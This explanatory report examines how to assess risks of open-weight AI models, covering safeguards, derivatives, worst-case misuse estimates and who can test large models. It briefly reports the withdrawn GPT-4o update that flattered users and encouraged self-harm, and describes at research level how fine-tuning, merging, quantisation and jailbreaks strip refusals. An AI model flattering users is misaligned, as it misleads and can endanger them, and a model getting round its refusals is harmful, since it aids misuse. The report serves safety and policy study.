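# Assessing the risks of open-weight AI models

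## Open-weight models and what a risk assessment must establish

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Examples of open-weight models include gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the models through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests).

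A risk assessment is meant to establish what serious harm a model could contribute to, how likely that harm is, and whether releasing the model is acceptable given that risk. Since 2023, companies that sell access to closed models have developed a fairly standard procedure for this. Much of it assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, which is no longer true once the weights are published.

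### What a download permits

People who have a model's weights can study them, change them, pass them on, and run them on their own or rented computers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). How easy a model is to run depends on its size. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), while others fit on a personal device. Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training the finished model further on new data. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes. The modified version is called a derivative, and whoever made it can publish it too.

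Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a permissive licence. Most developers of open-weight models release neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach conditions to use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which have a restrictive licence and come with code for running the model but not for training it. Their scale of access starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, followed by models available only through an app, through an API, or through an API that also allows some fine-tuning. The next levels are downloadable weights, then weights with data and code under some restrictions (such as BLOOM), and finally weights, data and code with no restrictions.

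The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people need more than the weights to study and modify a system properly. That is a fair complaint from a researcher who wants to know why a model learned what it did, or to rebuild it from scratch. It matters much less for misuse, because running a model without supervision or training the refusals out of it requires the weights but not the original data.

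### What open release is good for, and why the question is urgent

The best count of what researchers do with open weights is a 2025 study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its analysts compared more than 250 publications that used open models in ways requiring the weights with more than 130 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five of these, including compressing a model and combining it with others, are impossible without the weights. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly need the weights because closed APIs offer only limited versions of either. The eighth, prompting, works on any model, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. CSET picked the open-model papers because they needed the weights, so the study shows the range of work that weights make possible but provides little evidence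 of what share of all AI research depends on them.

Safety research is among the main beneficiaries of open weights. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, needs direct access to those computations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and attack a model with the same tools a real adversary would have.

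Open-weight models also have benefits outside research. A clinic or a bank can run a model without sending its data to anyone, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one. Security teams can run a model on their own infrastructure when they hunt for flaws or respond to an attack. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

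Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open-weight models may outweigh the risks when the models are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and add that this depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) quotes that judgement without the restriction. The restriction matters because the framework, which the Beijing-based group Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, covers the most capable open-weight models.

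Open-weight models are now close to having capabilities that developers themselves treat as dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Late in September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic has a stake in this dispute because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but most other parties have a stake too. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reads Xi Jinping's July speech on AI as a commitment to both openness and control, with the balance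 between them still undecided.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, and for open-weight models it matters a great deal where the safeguard sits.

Some safeguards are in the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this behavior is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

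Other safeguards operate outside the model. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, ask customers to identify themselves, and ban those who break the rules. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down.

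When someone runs a model's weights on their own machine, only the safeguards built into the weights still apply. The developer does not see the requests and has no account to ban. Some developers publish a filter with the model, but the user has to choose to switch it on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says that anyone can trivially disable such add-ons, but that they still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give other companies something to build into their products.

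Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong, since they also describe filtered training data as one of the most durable defences available. A user with the weights can try to undo either safeguard by further training, while a customer of a closed model generally has much less opportunity to do so.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. The host can run filters and ban customers, much as OpenAI can. Tse and colleagues see hosts and download platforms as the main remaining place for such checks. These checks help with careless users and casual abusers, but a determined person banned by one host can go to another or download the weights.

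### How developers assess a closed model

Most large developers have a procedure like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found the same components in most of them.

The assessment starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what skill and money, and by what steps. OpenAI concentrates on severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It looks at four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of control over the AI.

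Evaluators next test for dangerous capabilities. They give the model tasks that stand in for steps in the threat model, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A model can do badly on these tasks because nobody prompted it well or gave it the right tools. Drawing out its full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of one-off elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Only seven of the twelve policies METR reviewed included a commitment to elicit full capabilities.

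Evaluators then try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring, and estimate how much risk remains with all these safeguards in place.

The developer compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The tests are better at ruling this out than at proving it, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not show that the model had not.

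Crossing a threshold raises the standard that a model's safeguards must meet, but does not automatically block its release. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Once the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For example, Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards.

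A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse after release and fix what it missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, because copies are already on other people's machines.

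The table marks where this procedure leans on the developer's control.

| Step | Assumes control? | What the developer of a closed model can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly | It can screen customers and ban some of them, which narrows the list of people to worry about |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | The model it tests is the one people will use, with tools and fine-tuning options that it chooses |
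| Safeguard tests | Yes | Every user has to go through the filters and monitoring that it tested |
| Threshold | Partly | Restricted access absorbs some of the risk, so the line can sit higher |
| Release decision | Yes | It can widen access slowly, and take it back |
| Monitoring and correction | Yes | Requests pass through its servers, and a fix reaches everybody |

An open release reaches everyone at once, from ordinary users who run the model unchanged to teams with resources like the developer's. Tse and colleagues stress that these groups interact, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download. They therefore want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

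Developers also have less control over closed models than readers might infer from the table. Customers can sometimes override refusals through a fine-tuning API, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

OpenAI is still at an early stage in assessing manipulation, and thinks monitoring after deployment may address it better than testing beforehand. That approach is defensible for a closed model, but a developer who followed it for an open-weight model would have immature tests before release and hardly any monitoring afterwards.

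### What a model can do, what it will do, and what happens then

People who argue about whether a model is dangerous are often answering different questions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR reproduces, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities and from estimates of risk. Developers must define risk tiers by capabilities and may also use the other two.

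Capability is what the model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. Propensity is what the model tends to do, which for misuse mainly means whether it complies with harmful requests. Harm is what follows in the world, and it also depends on who is asking, what else they need, what they could have found elsewhere, and how well others can defend themselves.

Whether a model answers a dangerous question often doesn't show whether it can answer correctly, or whether a correct answer would help someone cause harm. A model that refuses every question on a biology test may be able to answer them all correctly. Another may answer every question but get them wrong, so its low refusal rate would look alarming even though its answers wouldn't help anyone build anything. Even correct answers may not be enough to cause harm. OpenAI notes that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material,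 specialised equipment and a great deal of classified knowledge, so a model that explained the physics perfectly would leave most of the obstacles in place.

The developer of a closed model can reasonably argue that low compliance makes up for high capability. The model could help with an attack, but it refuses, and filters catch most of what gets past the refusals. For an open-weight model, this argument works only for people who use the model unmodified. That is probably most people, and their safety is worth measuring. But the model's refusals at release are little evidence of what it will refuse for anyone who can fine-tune it or download a version someone else has fine-tuned. Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should look at the most a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights.

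To assess harm, Tse and colleagues propose weighing the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it runs against society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from the damage. Whether a model is acceptable could then depend on whether most hospitals have patched their software that year. This approach seems right but incomplete. They offer no scale for any of the four factors and ask for a "holistic judgment", so two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

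## Why an open-weight model gives assessors no fixed target

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, the safeguards around it, the tools it can use and the conditions it runs under, such as how long it may work on a task. They can also publish the modified model for others to use. The developer cannot see most of this activity or take the model back. A test of the model as released therefore covers only one of the versions people will use, and often not the one that matters most for safety.

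Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reached this conclusion in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, while the company was preparing to release gpt-oss. Other developers had estimated the harm from their open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instead calls for tests of a "reasonable range" of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped write, asks developers to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants". At least in their published documents, OpenAI and Z.ai agree that assessments should cover modified versions of a model.

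Developers can see the derivatives that people upload to public sites, but the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *Public Safety* in 2024 that other modifications are hard to monitor. Derivatives also build on each other. One person might fine-tune a model, a second might combine it with another model, and a third might compress the result to fit on a laptop. Casper and colleagues point out that these chains often cross borders, that anyone along the way can plant a hidden harmful behaviour, and that it is then hard to establish who is responsible.

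### What each kind of change can do

Fine-tuning can change what a model is willing to do, what it is able to do, or both. Wallace and colleagues distinguish between training a model not to refuse requests and training it to be better at a dangerous subject. Even fine-tuning done with no harmful intent can weaken refusals, and training a model for ordinary security work may also make it better at attacks.

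Fine-tuning can also reverse a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities. NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The center concluded that such a decision by a developer is "far from final". Doctors know of no disease that these viruses cause, so the episode shows how fast people can extend a model but is weaker evidence of how fast they can make it dangerous.

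Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In a common version, someone subtracts the original model's weights from those of a specialist copy to isolate the changes that made the copy good at, for instance, mathematics. They then add some or all of those changes to the original, often along with changes from other specialists. This requires no further training, so it costs almost nothing, and public sites host tens of thousands of merged models.

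Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models to test how merging affects refusals. The effect depended on the starting model and what was merged into it. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, originally complied with 20% of harmful requests. Merging in changes from an "uncensored" copy, whose makers had removed its refusals, raised this to as much as 61%. Changes from a model specialised in mathematics caused no such rise in Qwen. Mistral, a French model that refused less to begin with, refused even less after either addition. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may also behave unsafely in ways that none of its source models did.

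Some merges change how willing a model is to produce harmful text without changing its knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested blends of finished models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards those of the base model, while Qwen's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper concludes that blending adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the blend is at least as safe. That seems premature, because base models follow instructions poorly and are therefore awkward to use. A blend that follows instructions well but refuses less than the finished model could be more useful to an attacker than either of the models it was made from.

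Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. People do it to save money and usually check whether the answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also checked refusals in 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine of them, the answers stayed good but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The degree of compression does not explain this, because two formats that store weights in four bits accounted for seven of the nine cases, while in another four-bit format refusals never moved by more than three percentage points. The largest models had about seven billion weights, so bigger ones may behave differently. OpenAI largely avoided the problem with gpt-oss by compressing most of the weights to about four bits before it finished training, so the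 version it tested was already compressed.

A search tool can supply knowledge that a model's weights lack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models knew little about the subject, but answered questions on it well when given the relevant scientific abstract, which is roughly what a search tool would provide. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of such material, prevented this. But that safeguard and every other one the team tried failed when they combined the supplied text with fine-tuning. Testing each kind of change separately would have missed that. In the filtered models' favour, O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without an AI.

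A model's performance depends on how it is run, even if nobody changes the weights. In OpenAI's tests on competition mathematics, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the lowest level of reasoning effort without tools and 97.9% at the highest level with them. But the smaller gpt-oss model did worse at high effort than at medium on a test of airline customer service, so assessors cannot assume that the highest settings will show a model's best performance.

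Letting a model work for longer can also reveal abilities that a short test misses. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), about 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes no special skill. AISI has since warned about fixed limits in tests of software engineering, mathematics and healthcare tasks too. A company that hosts a model can cap how long it runs, but someone with their own copy is limited only by computing power and money.

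### One system, or the worst of many

The difference between the two kinds of assessment fits in a short formula. Let $s_0$ be the system as the developer ships it, meaning the weights together with the safeguards around them, the tools and the running conditions. Let $h(s)$ be the share of attempts at a particular harmful task that succeed when a capable person uses system $s$. The assessor of a closed model tries to estimate the danger of one deployed system:

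$$h(s_0)$$

Now let $m$ be a modification, or several together. Let $m(s_0)$ be the system it produces and $C(m)$ what it costs to make. For an attacker with budget $B$, the assessor of an open-weight model tries to estimate

$$H(B) = \max_{m:\; C(m) \le B} h(m(s_0))$$

$H(B)$ is the highest success rate the attacker can reach with any modification within budget $B$. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification that uses none of the budget, so $H(B)$ is never lower than $h(s_0)$, the success rate with the original model. $H(B)$ also never falls as the budget grows.

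Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure and available time, as well as their finances. Zhang wants developers to write this profile down before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise two careful assessors can disagree simply because they had different attackers in mind.

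In an example with invented numbers, a model succeeds at a harmful task in 40% of attempts, counting refusals as failures. The developer runs it behind filters that stop 95% of attempts. The other 5% get through, and 40% of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. The table shows what happens to the same model after an open release, ignoring the cost of the computer.

| System (all figures invented) | Cost of the modification | Success rate |
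|---|---|---|
| Closed, behind the developer's filters | Not available | 2% |
| Downloaded and run without filters | $0 | 40% |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing and to do the task better | $1,000 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned, with a search tool and a longer running time | $5,000 | 65% |

If these are the best modifications at each price, $H$ is 40% at $0, 55% at $1,000 and 65% at $5,000. A developer with a 10% limit could offer the closed version but should not publish the weights, because $H$ exceeds the limit even for attackers who spend nothing.

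Account bans widen the gap. Suppose the provider bans a customer after five attempts, and the attempts are independent. The customer's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With the unfiltered download, the chance over five attempts is 1 − 0.60⁵, or about 92%, and the provider can't prevent further attempts.

Because the formula takes a maximum, safer derivatives do not lower the result. An attacker can ignore a thousand fine-tuned copies that refuse more often than the original and pick another one. The maximum is the right measure for severe misuse, where one capable attacker may be enough, but it is a poor guide to accidents. A hospital that runs a compressed model needs to know how that version behaves, and a regulator worried about accidents needs to know which versions are popular. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider both the distribution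 of variants, which helps in assessing accidents, and the worst variant, which matters for severe misuse. The maximum is also only a success rate, and the risk still depends on how many people have each budget, how many would try, and how much damage a success would do.

Nobody can compute $H(B)$ exactly. Casper and colleagues note that a single fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and settings, and that a safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering can fail against another. An assessor therefore tries a few promising modifications and reports the worst result. These tests raise the lower bound on the maximum in the formula, but someone may always find a modification that works better. Tse and colleagues therefore overstate what such tests provide when they describe them as giving "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. In testimony quoted by Zhang, the machine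 learning researcher David Krueger similarly told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

### What a mistaken assessment costs

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew in April 2025. The update did well in automated tests before release, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the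 time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the fix.

OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. According to Casper and colleagues, the larger version was downloaded more than three million times a month from one site alone. If a comparable fault turned up, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Companies with products built on gpt-oss would have good reason to switch, although Tse and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees they would. Someone who wanted the model for an attack would keep the old copy, perhaps because of the fault. Irreversibility is therefore a bigger problem for misuse than for accidents, since the victims of an accident usually want the fault fixed.

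A wrong decision to release also does damage for longer when the weights are public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrongly approved model causes $1 million of harm a day. If a provider withdraws it after five days, the harm totals $5 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for 500 days, until defenders have adapted, the total is $500 million. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer of the open-weight model would need to be a hundred times less likely to make the mistake.

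Wrongly withholding a model's weights is easier to correct than wrongly releasing them, because the developer can still publish them later. The delay harms researchers, clinics and security teams that could have used the model, but that harm stops growing once the developer releases it.

An assessment that was correct on release day can also become too optimistic over time. As computing gets cheaper and people discover better ways to modify models, a given budget buys more, while the refusals in an old copy stay the same. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised performance. If something similar happens to a closed model, the provider can test it again and tighten the filters. After an open release, retesting can only inform people of the risk.

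### Closed models change too

A closed model is not a fixed target either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and admits that it did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. An outside tester's report could go out of date without the tester knowing. Capabilities can change in the same way. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview from later in its development, and in 3 of 10 attempts this version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

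Customers can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, where the provider allows that, or by jailbreaking it, which means finding a prompt that gets past its refusals. The formula $h(s_0)$ therefore makes closed models look safer than they are. A fairer formula would also take the maximum for closed models over everything a customer can do through the provider's interface. In the invented example, a jailbreak that got half of all attempts past the filters would raise the success rate from 2% to 20%.

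This objection narrows the gap between the two kinds of model, but the provider still has some control over what customers can do. It can inspect the data they submit for fine-tuning, add examples that reinforce refusals, and block a jailbreak once it starts to spread. NTIA judged these measures unreliable when the weights are public. The 20% in the example might last only until the provider noticed, whereas the 40% for the downloaded model would be permanent.

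Downloaded weights are in one respect more stable to study than a closed model, because no provider can replace them. A researcher who keeps a copy can repeat a test years later with the same software and settings, and can find out whether the first tester made a mistake. The studies by Kadadekar and by Ma and colleagues relied on this stability, because measuring the effect of a merge or a compression requires an unchanged original. Outsiders can also check a developer's own work. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and say that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the model card's. Outsiders can rerun the public tests on the version that OpenAI released, whereas with a closed model they would have to take the company's word that the difference was small.

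Anyone can study the published file of an open-weight model, and that file doesn't change. But people can use it in an open-ended range of ways, which the developer can't narrow after release.

Safety reviews of open-weight models are useful even though bad actors can modify the models, because every derivative starts from the released weights, and what those weights contain affects how much work an attacker has left to do. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers people who think modification makes these reviews pointless by arguing that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison with distillation is weak, because distillation trains a new model on another model's answers and leaves the closed model and its safeguards unchanged. Reviews must also cover modified versions, because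 otherwise a developer could pass with refusals that, as MacCarthy acknowledges, sometimes take only minutes to remove.

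## Who can test open-weight models, and when

To test modified versions of a model, someone has to make them first, and few people can do that for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone may download the 1.56-terabyte file for free from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Anyone may therefore test Kimi K3, but a serious risk assessment also requires computers to run the model, experts to judge its answers, and dangerous questions to ask it, so few organisations could carry one out.

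### Running and retraining the largest models

Kimi K3 barely fits on one Nvidia machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, which develops software for running models. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, but that advice is about efficiency, and a tester can manage with fewer. One user got the model working on 16 H200 chips, which are older still, and described the attempt in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. A bug stopped one of the two programs they tried, and most of the official instructions assumed newer hardware.

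GLM-5.3 is easier to run. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card lists 753 billion weights, and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per weight. Z.ai's own files use at least eight. A tester who uses the smaller version to save money is testing a heavily compressed derivative, which may refuse less often than the original, as Kadadekar found with smaller models.

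Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. Applied Compute, a company that trains Kimi K3, explains that the computers have to hold the weights, a proposed correction for each weight, a record of past corrections, and the intermediate results for the text in use. It takes less memory to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The cloud company Spheron estimates that, at 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 needs 6,060 gigabytes to run, 9,090 to train an adapter and 24,241 to fine-tune all the weights. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so full fine-tuning would take at least 172 of them. These estimates are rough, as Spheron's figure for running the model at four bits, 1,515 gigabytes, is less than the size of the model's file.

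Nvidia's instructions for fine-tuning an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, give a better idea of what people use in practice. The recipe, in the company's NeMo Automodel training software, uses 32 machines with eight H100 chips each, or 256 chips in total. Kimi K2.5 has one trillion weights, little more than a third as many as Kimi K3. Renting the chips would cost about $18,000 a day, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

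These costs are falling. Applied Compute cut the number of chips it needs for each training copy of Kimi K3 by about 40%. Fireworks AI offers adapter training at a price per token, so the customer needs no hardware (*Kimi K3 on Fireworks*). Fireworks recommends adapters for changing a model's behaviour and style. They therefore suit a tester who wants to know whether training removes the model's refusals, but are less useful for finding out how much virology the model could learn. The host could also refuse to train on harmful data.

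Few people seem to have fine-tuned GLM-5.3. Its Hugging Face page lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, but only three fine-tuned ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because one person can download a model many times and private versions don't appear there.

Tse and colleagues argue that the expense limits misuse of the largest models mostly to well-resourced actors. The expense also reduces the number of testers. A shortage of capable teams hinders testing more than it hinders attacks, because one team can supply every other attacker with an unsafe derivative, while testers have to search for many different weaknesses.

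Independent research on open-weight models is plentiful, but much of it uses models far smaller than today's largest. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), the CSET study described earlier, mostly covered models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which can run on one chip or a small cluster. Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the largest models in that range. The study reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, so it can't show how many groups work on today's largest models, but the hardware figures suggest that the number is small.

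### Experts, dangerous material and permission

A good test of hacking ability is cheap to run once someone has built it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Building the test takes skilled work. Experts designed the simulated network, and the institute thinks a human specialist would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The hardest of the institute's shorter tasks correspond to ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. Getting the best performance out of a model also takes skill. The institute made no special effort to do this with the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

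Biological risks are harder to test than hacking because software can check whether a model broke into a computer, but not whether its instructions for growing a virus would work. Judging that takes people who have done similar laboratory work. A good set of test questions and answers is also hazardous, because it shows which steps would hold up an attacker and how to get past them. Testers have good reason to keep such material private, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test. Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a thorough test needs staff with security clearance and a government's cooperation.

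Testers who have a copy of an open-weight model don't need a provider's permission to test it. Some providers of closed models give special access to researchers who study defence. Academics who study attacks find that access much harder to get, Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge said in an interview for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

The law still requires testers to get the owner's permission before they let a model attack a real computer, which is one reason to build simulated networks. Licences can also make testing harder. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. This doesn't stop anyone from testing a private copy, but it could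 reduce the number of hosts that offer the model to people without the hardware to run it.

Governments can afford all this. The former State Department official who wrote the article thinks $60 million a year would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body, enough capacity to test Chinese models regularly. The article gives no breakdown, but at $460 for ten attempts at a simulated attack, the test runs would account for very little of the total.

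### What each level of access permits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that how much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. A tester who can only prompt a model sees only its answers to the prompts they thought to try. If none of those answers is dangerous, the model may be safe, or the tester may have missed a prompt that would produce a dangerous answer.

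A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. They can also examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't otherwise show. Training data, documentation and the developer's test results help the tester decide where to look.

| Access | Tests it permits | What the tester still can't do |
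|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Tests of capability and refusals, jailbreaks, tasks with tools | Modify the model, or reliably separate its behaviour from the host's filters |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Prompting, plus training on data and with methods that the provider accepts | Choose the training method freely, or examine the model's internals |
| Full weights | Unrestricted fine-tuning, merging and compression, examination of internals, runs without filters | Check directly what the model learned from |
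| Weights with training data and documentation | Everything possible with the weights, plus checks on whether the developer removed hazardous material and whether test questions were in the training data | Foresee every modification that others will make |

This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because attackers will have the weights. A tester who can only prompt the model has less access than the attackers whose behaviour the test is supposed to predict. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for audits with full access to the weights and internal states. Publishing the weights gives everyone the third level of access in the table, but not the fourth, since most developers keep their training data private.

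The CSET study is consistent with this, since Miller and colleagues found that researchers with closed models did little but prompt them. But Miller and colleagues sorted papers by how researchers used the models and did not count the dangers those researchers found, so the study can't show that auditors with the weights catch more problems. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They found that fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every safeguard they tried, which a tester limited to prompting could not have discovered.

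Testers don't always use the access that open weights give them. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 after its release, warns that some of its figures on refusals and knowledge partly measure the hosting provider's behaviour. Its results on persuasion and on behaviour that people didn't intend also differed several-fold between two configurations. Anzen published its logs and settings, so readers can take these limitations into account. Casper, Ezell and colleagues want all auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers need that information to interpret the results properly.

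### Testing before and after the weights are public

Only the developer and the people it invites can test the weights before release. Anyone can test them afterwards, but by then it is too late to prevent the release because of what they find.

Findings that come after a model's release can still warn defenders and customers, and they may apply to the next model. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released it. This was too late to affect GLM-5.2 but five weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and differs only in its later training. Anyone who had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for hacking that July would have had early evidence about what GLM-5.3 might do.

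In a staged release, the developer opens an interface before publishing the weights, which gives outsiders some time to test the model. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its apps and API and promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot said in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that it was settling technical details with hosting partners and software maintainers in the meantime.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, used the interval to test the model's hacking ability. On July 23 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the model well behind the best closed models. Moonshot released the weights four days later.

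The institutes tested Kimi K3 in one week, which limited what they could do, and because of the way it was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to wait for the public weights before running its standard tests. The early findings were therefore little help in judging how dangerous a fine-tuned version could be. Moonshot had also announced the release date before the institutes reported. If the results had been alarming, defenders would have had four days' notice, but Moonshot would have had to change its plans to stop the release.

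Z.ai, by contrast, gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. When it announced the model on August 14, it said it would withhold them for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

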